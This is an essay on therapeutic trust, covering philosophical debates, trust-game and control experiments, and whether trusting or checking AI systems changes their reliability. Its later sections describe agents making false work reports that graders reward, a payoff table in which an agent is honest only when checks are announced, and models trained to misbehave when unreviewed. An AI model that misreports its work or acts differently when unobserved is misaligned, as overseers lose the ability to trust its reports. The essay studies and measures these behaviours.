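So the more you need such reasons to trust someone, the less you trust them. Hieronymi accepts that people often use the word "trust" more loosely, and proposes this as a refinement of the ordinary idea.

Holton's main example is a drama exercise in which someone stands in a circle of people, shuts her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch her. He thinks she can decide to trust them even if she is very unsure that they will catch her. Hieronymi replies that the person falling might conclude that they will catch her, in which case any remaining fear is irrational and she only has to overcome it. Or she might remain in doubt and fall anyway, perhaps to build trust within the group. Her fear is then reasonable, and she has to convince herself that the risk is worth taking. Hieronymi calls this second case *entrusting*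 and regards it as less than full trust.

A person may notice whether you trust her or only entrust something to her. Suppose you have agreed to meet Hieronymi at a restaurant to plan an event, then hear that all her friends are celebrating a promotion elsewhere that evening. You doubt she'll come, but you go anyway. If she arrives and learns that you doubted her, she can fairly complain that you didn't trust her. She would have less to complain about if she had stood you up several times before, because the most she could reasonably expect then is entrusting, where you go despite your doubt.

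Hieronymi thinks doubt matters even more when the question is whether to believe what someone says. Suppose others accuse your friend of an important mistake, and she tells you she didn't make it and asks you to trust her. You can act as though she is telling the truth, for the sake of the friendship, but you can't believe her for that reason, because the friendship has no bearing on whether she made the mistake. Holton disagrees. He thinks you can decide to trust her to speak honestly, and that this decision can cause you to believe her. Hieronymi answers that such a belief would be unstable, because you would know it came from something unrelated to its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that people may be unable to will themselves to trust without any evidence of trustworthiness.

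So the shopkeeper can put the employee in charge of the till for his own good, but she can't believe his explanation of why it is £20 short just because believing him would be good for him. She needs some reason to think the explanation is true.

### Carter's reply

Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, rejects the idea that therapeutic trust is a lesser kind of trust. One of Hieronymi's arguments for that idea compares two people who tell you a secret, one who fully believes you will keep it and one who has doubts. You reveal both secrets for the same reasons. Hieronymi thinks you betray the confident person more, because there was more trust to betray. Carter replies that the confident person's certainty might be completely irrational, and that it is hard to see why irrational certainty would make the betrayal worse.

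Hieronymi also argues that people can fairly complain when someone trusts them without believing in them. A teenager might say, "But you don't really trust me." Carter replies that the teenager could just as well be grateful, since someone who trusted him despite having doubts must *really* have trusted him. Both reactions seem natural, so neither settles what counts as full trust. But the teenager's reaction matters to a therapeutic truster, because he is probably less likely to do what he was trusted to do if he feels insulted than if he feels grateful.

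Carter also criticizes two attempts to account better for therapeutic trust. Karen Frost-Arnold (2014) says that trusting someone means accepting, when making plans, that they will do what you trust them to do. This doesn't require belief, so it could cover both ordinary and therapeutic trust. But a parent who lends a teenager the car may buy extra insurance in case he crashes it. The parent isn't planning on the car coming back safely, but surely still trusts him therapeutically.

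Karen Jones (2004) says a therapeutic truster thinks the other person *ought* to come through, rather than being optimistic that they will. Carter's counterexample is a chief executive who gives a junior employee an enormous responsibility in the hope of starting a romance. The executive knows no one could reasonably expect the employee to manage the task, and so doesn't think the employee ought to succeed. Carter also argues that optimism is compatible with doubt. A parent can focus on a teenager's good qualities, and on the times he did better than expected, without believing he will bring the car back.

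Carter's own solution is to distinguish two kinds of therapeutic trust. *Default therapeutic trust* comes with ordinary trust. You ask a reliable friend to look after your house because you want the pets fed, but your trust may also strengthen the friendship. You show *overriding therapeutic trust* when you give the job to your 16-year-old nephew, who has no record of responsibility. If you cared only about the pets, you would choose the friend, so the aim of building trust has to override your doubts about him.

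In Carter's view, overriding therapeutic trust succeeds only if the other person does what you trusted them to do and this builds trust. If you trust your nephew to look after your house, it fails if he throws a party and his guests steal things, even if the two of you are closer afterwards. It also fails if he looks after the house well but trusts you no more than before, or trusts you more for some unrelated reason.

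Succeeding at this takes skill. Your nephew won't gain much from looking after a cactus because it's too easy, while the chief executive's task is so hard that the employee will probably fail. The other person also has to be open to trust. Carter imagines asking a troubled teenager, Diane, to babysit. In one version, a recent trauma has made her unable to trust anyone. She looks after the children well, but your trust in her makes no difference. In another, she holds a grudge against you. Babysitting makes her more trustworthy in general, but doesn't improve her relationship with you.

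Your trust in the resentful Diane fails by Carter's standard, although it might succeed by Horsburgh's. To someone deciding how far to trust Diane next time, her increased reliability matters more than whether she likes you. Carter's distinction therefore helps explain what therapeutic trust is for, but doesn't show how often it works.

### Experiments on trust

In *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, Nickel (2017) observes that the concept of trust remains ambiguous and contested despite much work by philosophers and others. Economists usually avoid the problem by studying a simple game. One player, the truster, can keep a safe sum of money or give the other player, the trustee, control over a larger one. The trustee can then share the money fairly or keep most of it. Handing over control counts as trust whether the truster does it out of confidence, hope or a liking for gambling.

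Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith tested this with a trust game in *Positive Reciprocity and Intentions in Trust Games* (2003). The truster could end the game with $20 for each player or let the trustee decide. The trustee could then give both players $25, or take $30 and leave the truster with $15. In a second version, the truster had no choice, so the trustee always decided. About 65% of trustees chose the equal split when the truster had chosen to trust them, compared with 33% when the truster had no choice. The money at stake was the same, so trustees seem to have responded to the truster's decision. But the experiment was small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

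Trustees might also have been returning a favour. By trusting them, the truster had given up a safe $20 and allowed them to gain. Pettit's explanation requires that they respond instead to the truster's confidence in them.

Michael Bacharach, Gerardo Guerra and Daniel Zizzo tried to separate these motives in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (2007). They asked trusters how confident they were that the trustee would honour their trust. They then gave trustees some evidence of the truster's confidence and asked them to estimate it. They also varied the payoffs to distinguish trust-responsiveness from a wish to repay kindness, to help someone in need or to avoid unequal shares. Trustees who thought the truster was more confident were considerably more likely to honour the trust. Seeing the truster as kind or in need strengthened this effect but made little difference on its own.

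The main difficulty with such results is that a trustee's intention may cause her belief about the truster's confidence, rather than the reverse. If she already intends to share the money, she may assume that most people would, and therefore that the truster expects it. Giving trustees evidence, as Bacharach and colleagues did, should reduce this problem, but trustees can still interpret the same evidence differently.

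Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues addressed the problem more directly in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010). They asked players what they expected to receive and told their partners the answer before the partners decided. If people try to live up to what others expect, partners who learned of high expectations should have given more, but the correlation between expectations and giving was close to zero.

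This is strong evidence against the simplest version of trust-responsiveness, in which people become more reliable whenever they learn that someone expects it. It is weaker evidence against the philosophers' accounts. Someone who sees a number from a stranger learns that the stranger expects money, but not necessarily that the stranger thinks well of them, and learns little about what they could be. But Bacharach and colleagues also studied strangers, and found a strong effect. The two results are hard to reconcile, and together they suggest that the effect depends a good deal on how people learn that someone trusts them.

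### Experiments on control

If trust makes people more reliable, checking up on them might make them less so. Baier wrote that trust is "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home from work, then secretly follows the car. By doing so, the follower seems to have stopped trusting the driver. A secret check can't affect the driver's behaviour, though, unless the driver finds out.

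Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of open control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the worker, had 120 points and could give some to another player, the employer, who received two points for each point given. Before the worker decided, the employer could either require a minimum contribution or leave the choice to the worker. Workers said how much they would give in each case before they learned what their employer had chosen.

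| Minimum the employer could require | Average given if the employer required it | Average given if the employer didn't | Employers who required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 | 26% |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 | 29% |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 | 48% |

Requiring a minimum contribution of 5 or 10 points clearly reduced the average, even though a minimum should help an employer when workers are selfish and would otherwise give nothing. Many workers who would otherwise have given generously gave less, and some said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust. Workers gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum than when the employer did, which suggests that they objected to the employer's decision rather than to the restriction itself.

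Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with the 5-point and 10-point minimums and 476 participants in total. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), they report that many workers gave less when the employer set a minimum, but this reaction usually wasn't strong enough to make the minimum significantly less effective.

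Both results are possible because control affects people differently. Suppose that, without a minimum, six out of ten workers would give 30 points and the other four nothing, for an average of 18. A minimum of 10 forces the four selfish workers to give 10 each. If it annoys the generous workers so much that they give only 20, the average falls to 16. If they still give 28, the average rises to 20.8. The generous workers give less in both cases, but the employer loses only when that reduction is larger than the gain from the selfish workers.

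The replications probably give a better estimate of the typical effect size, since they involved several groups of participants. They don't show that control is harmless in ordinary life, where an offended employee may hold a grudge for years. Neither study shows that trust makes people more honest in the long run. The workers were students making one decision about a stranger, whereas a therapeutic truster usually knows the other person and hopes to change more than one decision.

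### When reliability depends on trust

Matching trust to reliability becomes harder if reliability depends on trust. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let *t* be how much the shopkeeper trusts the employee, from 0 to 1, and suppose the probability that he handles the money honestly on a given day is

0.5 + 0.4*t*.

Suppose a man is honest with a woman 50% of the time if she doesn't trust him at all and 90% of the time if she trusts him completely. If his honesty rises linearly with her trust, *t*, measured from 0 to 1, then her trust matches his reliability when *t* = 0.5 + 0.4*t*, which gives a *t* of about 0.83.

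If she begins with a trust of only 0.2, he will be honest 58% of the time. This record is accurate, but it shows only how he behaves when she hardly trusts him. If she raises her trust to 0.58 to match it, he will be honest 73% of the time, so the record understated how honest he would be when she trusted him more.

A different employee might become careless or dishonest when he thinks nobody is checking. Suppose he handles the money honestly with probability 0.9 − 0.4*t*, where *t* is the level of trust. Trust and reliability now match when *t* = 0.9 − 0.4*t*, or *t* is about 0.64. A good record under strict supervision would overstate how well he would do without it.

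The table shows what happens if, after each period, the shopkeeper sets her trust equal to the reliability she has just seen.

| Period | Trust in the responsive employee | His reliability | Trust in the careless employee | His reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 58% | 0.20 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 73% | 0.82 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 79% | 0.57 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 82% | 0.67 | 63% |

She approaches the matching level in both cases, steadily with the responsive employee and by overshooting with the careless one, but only because she keeps adjusting her trust. If she had refused to raise it until the responsive employee proved himself at 80%, he would have stayed at 58%.

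There may also be more than one level at which trust matches reliability. Suppose a shopkeeper's employee is honest 40% of the time if his trust in her is below 0.6, and 80% of the time if it is higher. A shopkeeper whose trust is 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one whose trust is 0.8. Both could justify their opinion of her by pointing to her record, but the more trusting shopkeeper loses much less money.

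Trust-responsiveness also challenges the third step of Hieronymi's argument, the claim that the good trust would do has no bearing on what the other person will do. If the shopkeeper knows that trusting the employee makes him more honest, she has a reason to believe he will be honest once she trusts him. Hieronymi could reply that this is only what Faulkner calls predictive trust, which a trickster could also have in a victim. But predictive trust is enough if the shopkeeper only wants to know how reliable the employee will be.

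The shopkeeper can also act more trustingly than she feels. If she gives the responsive employee complete control of the till, he will be honest 90% of the time, and she can privately hold that accurate expectation while acting as if she had no doubts. If he wants her good opinion, finding out about her doubts could weaken the effect, but if he is responding to her hope, she can be open about them. She can also insure the money. As Carter points out about the teenager's car, insurance limits the loss but leaves the other person just as free to let you down.

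In practice, the shopkeeper won't have a formula for how an employee responds to trust, so she has to vary how much she trusts him and compare the results. Years of records under the same close supervision don't show what he would do without it. Starting with small sums limits her losses, but an employee who is honest with £20 may not be honest with £2,000. A very small sum may also have little effect on him, just as Carter's nephew would gain little from looking after a cactus.

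## Can trust change how an AI system behaves?

There is hardly any evidence that trusting an AI system makes it more reliable. Some language models behave differently when their instructions mention a check or a penalty, but researchers have barely tested what happens when someone tells a model that they trust it. Trust can also influence later versions of a model through training. This influence may be harmful, because a false report that nobody checks can earn the same reward as a true one.

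### What responding to trust would require

Trust can make a person more reliable if the person notices it, cares about it and acts differently because of it. An AI system might meet each of these conditions in some form.

Within a conversation, a model can detect trust only if something in its input reveals it. If a programmer writes "I won't check this patch, because I trust you", the coding agent can take that into account. If she merges the patch without comment after the agent has finished, it receives no sign of her trust. By contrast, a shop employee knows when the shopkeeper has left him alone with the till.

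Caring about the truster's good opinion is a harder condition to meet. On Pettit's account, the employee stays honest because he wants the shopkeeper to think well of him. Training on people's ratings may give a model a similar tendency to seek approval, whether or not it feels anything. But that tendency favours honesty only if false reports lose approval, and convincing false reports don't lose it. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a copy of o3 kept its promises far more often after learning that its grader rewarded honesty. That resembles an employee who is honest because of the security camera more than one who values the shopkeeper's good opinion.

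Trust can change a model's behavior in two ways. Within a conversation, the model can respond to statements about whether it is trusted or checked, though the effect usually ends when the conversation does. Trust can also change the model itself through training. If people accept certain reports without checking them, and the developer treats acceptance as a sign of success in training, later versions will produce more reports like them.

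### Can anyone trust an AI, or only rely on it?

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. He accepts that someone can have confidence in an AI, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. He thinks trust also requires the possibility of betrayal and a certain kind of motive, and he argues that AI lacks both:

- If trust depends on goodwill, the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. AI feels nothing about what happens, so nothing can move it in this way.
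- If trust depends on a commitment, the trusted party must be a fair target for blame. When an AI causes harm, the blame belongs to the people who built or used it.
- If trust is only a prediction based on past behaviour, then it is just reliance under another name.

One of his examples is a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when a passenger needs to get to hospital. Her husband may feel let down, but it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since it couldn't have done otherwise.

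Ryan's first argument includes in the definition of trust that the trusted party can be moved by someone counting on it. However, we can't predict how a model will behave from this definition. If an agent wrote more accurate reports whenever a user said she was counting on it, Ryan could still say that the agent had processed her words without being moved by them. The user would still have good reason to say them, because she would get more accurate reports.

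Ryan also limits his argument to narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and today's language models don't fit that description well. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, call the assumption that AI can't reciprocate trust "increasingly outdated" because recent models have sophisticated social and cognitive abilities. This is a good reason to test how models respond to trust, but it doesn't answer Ryan's argument, since a system could be socially skilled without feeling anything.

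In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al also opposes applying the idea of trust to AI, but he raises two other objections to Ryan's kind of view. The first is that some people do experience trust in AI. The second is that people trust animals and institutions, so it isn't obvious why AI should be different. Ryan replies that an owner whose dog tears up the couch is disappointed, not betrayed, and that eBay users trust the company or the people in it but only rely on its website. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) makes a similar division, holding that trustworthy AI requires reliable technology and trustworthy people around it.

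This division has a practical advantage. If a coding agent falsely claims to have read every file, its developer can't escape responsibility by saying the agent betrayed the user.

### Trustworthiness without a mind

Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that AI can be trustworthy even if it has no feelings, will or character. In their view, something is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and an AI's obligations come from its function.

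An AI system's function can come from its designer's intentions, or from a history of benefits that explains why systems of its type continue to exist. Suppose a company intentionally designs a cancer-detection system that can't recognise simple tumours. The system works as intended, but it fails at the function its type has acquired, because people keep using such systems to find tumours. Simion and Kelp say that the acquired function takes priority when the two conflict, so the system is less trustworthy than one that finds simple tumours.

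They prefer this account to Hawley's, which defines being trustworthy as not leaving commitments unfulfilled. On Hawley's account, a self-driving car that never committed to taking anyone anywhere would count as trustworthy. Similarly, an agent that never reported whether it had finished a job would make no false reports, but it would fail at one of the things users need it for.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, finds the account promising for cancer detection, where the system's function is to represent something, but doubts that it extends easily to AIs with other functions. The account should also suit self-reports, since their purpose is to represent what the agent did or how likely it is to be right.

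Training raises a different difficulty. If a type of agent survived training because its reports persuaded graders, its acquired function might be to persuade rather than to inform. Simion and Kelp could reply that people keep using such agents because their reports usually contain useful information, but this reply becomes weaker the more often the reports are false.

*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) argues that AI doesn't need to be morally trustworthy. People can decide how far to rely on a system if they know how reliable it is, and the paper cites evidence that showing them reliability scores helps them do so. One such score is F1, which combines the share of a system's alerts that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Yang and colleagues' detector of unfaithful claims, for instance, has an F1 of about 0.89.

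A score describes an AI system's reliability only under the conditions tested. Suppose an agent's reports are true 95% of the time when its instructions mention a review and 70% of the time when they don't. A single score would be wrong in at least one of these situations. If someone measured both rates, giving users both scores would solve the problem, so Dorsch and Deroy's position doesn't depend on AI behaving the same way however people treat it.

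### Trust games with language models

Yan and colleagues used a version of the trust game in which one player starts with $10 and sends some of it to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers showed each of 20 language models the results of five exchanges and asked it to predict what share the second player would return. They then used the prediction to simulate five new exchanges, showed those to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. The predictions gradually stopped depending on the starting figures and settled on a share that reflected the model's prior assumptions.

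An earlier review of human experiments found that people return 37.2% on average. At that rate, the sender makes a small profit, getting back $1.12 for each dollar sent. GPT-4.1's assumed returns were closest to the human results, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were lower.

These are mostly predictions about other players. To test whether they also describe a model's own conduct, Yan and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one earlier exchange and had it decide how much to return. A formula that combined this exchange with GPT-4.1's usual assumptions had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts it returned, but a formula that treated every rate of return as equally likely beforehand reached 0.79. Most of the correlation therefore seems to come from the exchange in the prompt, which suggests that GPT-4.1 largely followed what it had just seen another player do.

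Earlier models were even harder to predict. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in late 2023 and early 2024. All three returned money that a selfish player would have kept, and ChatGPT-4 returned more than people did unless the researchers told it to be selfish. Instructions to play selfishly or unselfishly changed the results more than the choice of model or game did. The models' reactions to the other player's moves looked mostly random, whereas trust-responsiveness would require them to react consistently to the other player's trust.

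That result might not apply to current models. The test also gave the models little chance to respond to another party, because in each request a model played many games against itself. The human results came from only 82 people, all of them women.

*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out that trust games reflect the constraints of experiments on people, and recommends testing AI agents on more significant economic cooperation. It also notes that people sometimes send money even when the other player can't return any, so generosity can look like trust. Similarly, a model that returns half of what it receives as the second player may be repaying trust, or may have learned that equal splits are fair. Building on the human experiment by McCabe and colleagues, researchers could distinguish the two by comparing what a model returns when the first player chose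 to trust it with what it returns when the first player had no choice.

### Telling a model that someone is watching

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) measured how often models report what influenced their answers. For example, a user might say which answer she believes, and the model might agree with her without mentioning her opinion in its written reasoning. Under normal conditions, models left about 80% of such influences unreported.

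Telling the models that someone was watching their reasoning raised the share of influences they reported by 1.1 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Warning them that responses that hid influences would be flagged raised it by about 6 points, which would still leave roughly three-quarters unreported.

The warning may have worked better because it mentioned a consequence, but it also told the models what to disclose, so part of the effect could come from clearer instructions. Directly asking models to acknowledge influences made them more likely to report influences that hadn't affected them. The experiment dealt with observation and penalties, so its results can't establish what a model would do if a user said she trusted it.

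A model also has no easy way to tell whether a user means what she says about trust. *TrustMI* (2026) describes a method for changing how much a model relies on user claims it can't verify. The researchers generated 2,000 contrasting conversations and used them to find adjustments to model activations that could make each of six models either more or less trusting. The adjustments also changed the models' behavior in simulations with harmful requests and with malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

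"I trust you and won't check" is also a claim of this kind. A more trusting model might be more likely to believe it, but might also be more likely to believe a malicious user, so developers have reason to be careful about encouraging that trust.

### What Anthropic promises Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written mainly for Claude to read, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, and to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic acknowledges that this requires Claude to trust the company's intentions.

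In return, Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning, seek Claude's feedback on major decisions and "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". It hopes for "trusted communication in both directions". It has also committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released or used significantly inside the company for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. When it retires a model, it will interview the model and record any preferences about future models.

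These commitments apply whether or not the model answers honestly. A promised reward for telling the truth would give a model an incentive to be honest, if the model believed the promise and valued the reward. An unconditional promise could improve honesty only indirectly, for example if the model tended to respond to goodwill with honesty.

Most of the constitution doesn't rely on therapeutic trust. Anthropic says that people usually trust someone's judgement as far as checks or a track record justify, and that an AI's autonomy should grow as people find ways to verify its judgement. It also says it doesn't want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting Anthropic's reasons.

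But one part of Anthropic's approach resembles McGeer's idea that people can live up to someone's hope in them. Anthropic suggests that Claude's commitment to safety may be partly a matter of how Claude interprets itself, and hopes Claude will choose safety as an ideal to strive for. It also says that training a model in a narrow habit can affect its general character. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. If so, how developers treat a model during training could influence how it behaves elsewhere.

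Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but there seems to be no published experiment on whether the constitution's statements about mutual trust make Claude more reliable. Claude Opus 5's frequent false claims on OverclaimBench don't settle the question, because it might have made even more without those statements.

*Social Priors* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that such text can affect a model's behavior. The researchers trained models on descriptions of AI users as either helpful or harmful to others, then had them play a game in which they chose how much of $10 to send to another player. After ten exchanges in which the other player had repaid them well, models trained on the negative descriptions sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. Models trained on the positive descriptions sent about $8.60 to both.

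So training on descriptions of a group can change how a model treats that group. But both sets of models sent more than the original model when they knew nothing about the other player's record, which complicates the result. The games also measured how much the models trusted people, whereas users need to know whether models deserve trust. A more relevant test would be to train two copies of a model on documents that differ only in the developer's promises, then compare each copy's reports of its work with its logs.

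Promises may also have little effect if the model has reason to doubt them. Anthropic admits that its wish to be honest with Claude conflicts with its need to test Claude in artificial situations. The company also expects to revise the constitution, and Mowshowitz agrees in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early to make the document hard to amend. Keeping it easy to amend is sensible, but it makes the promises less binding.

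### Trusting too much and checking too openly

Suppose a programmer accepts every work report from an AI agent without checking it, hoping that her trust will make the agent more careful. A shopkeeper's employee might feel that he owes her something after she overlooks his mistake. But if the AI's developer later uses the programmer's acceptance as a training reward, it will have the same effect as a grader that never checks the agent's log, because the training data will record an overlooked mistake as a success.

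Checking can also teach the wrong lesson if the agent can tell when it will happen. Take the grading scheme from earlier, in which an agent that skips files gets 0.4 points for admitting it, 1 for an undetected false claim and −3 for a detected one. Suppose the developer checks 20% of jobs:

| Agent's policy after skipping files | Average score, unpredictable checks | Average score, announced checks |
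|---|---|---|
| Always admit it | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always claim a complete review | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Admit it only when a check is announced | – | 0.88 |

The agent does best by always being honest when it cannot predict the developer's checks. If the developer does the same amount of checking but announces each check beforehand, the agent does best by being honest only when it will be checked.

Researchers have trained models to behave this way so that others can practise detecting it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), pairs of instructions differed in only one clause, which said either that someone would review the model's replies or that the replies would go straight to the user. The test models learned to misbehave only with the second version, while comparison models learned to behave well with both. Ordinary training may not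 produce such a clear difference, but a developer whose training environments reveal which jobs get checked would teach models a similar lesson.

An agent that had learned this lesson would look excellent in any audit it knew about. To detect this, a developer could give an agent the same jobs with and without a notice that someone will check its report, then check every report, whether or not it gave notice. With 300 jobs in each version, the developer would almost certainly detect a drop in true reports from 95% with the notice to 85% without it, but would usually miss a drop to 93%.

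The same method could test whether trust helps. The developer would need four versions of the instructions: one with a notice that reports will be checked, one with a statement of trust, one with both, and one with neither. This is because "I trust you" alone might suggest to the agent that nobody will check. If the statement made reports more accurate whether or not the agent expected a check, that would be good evidence of trust-responsiveness. The experiment would require some deception, since the developer would have to tell the agent that nobody would check its reports when someone would. If later models learned about such experiments from their training data, they would have less reason to believe a developer who truthfully told them that nobody would check.
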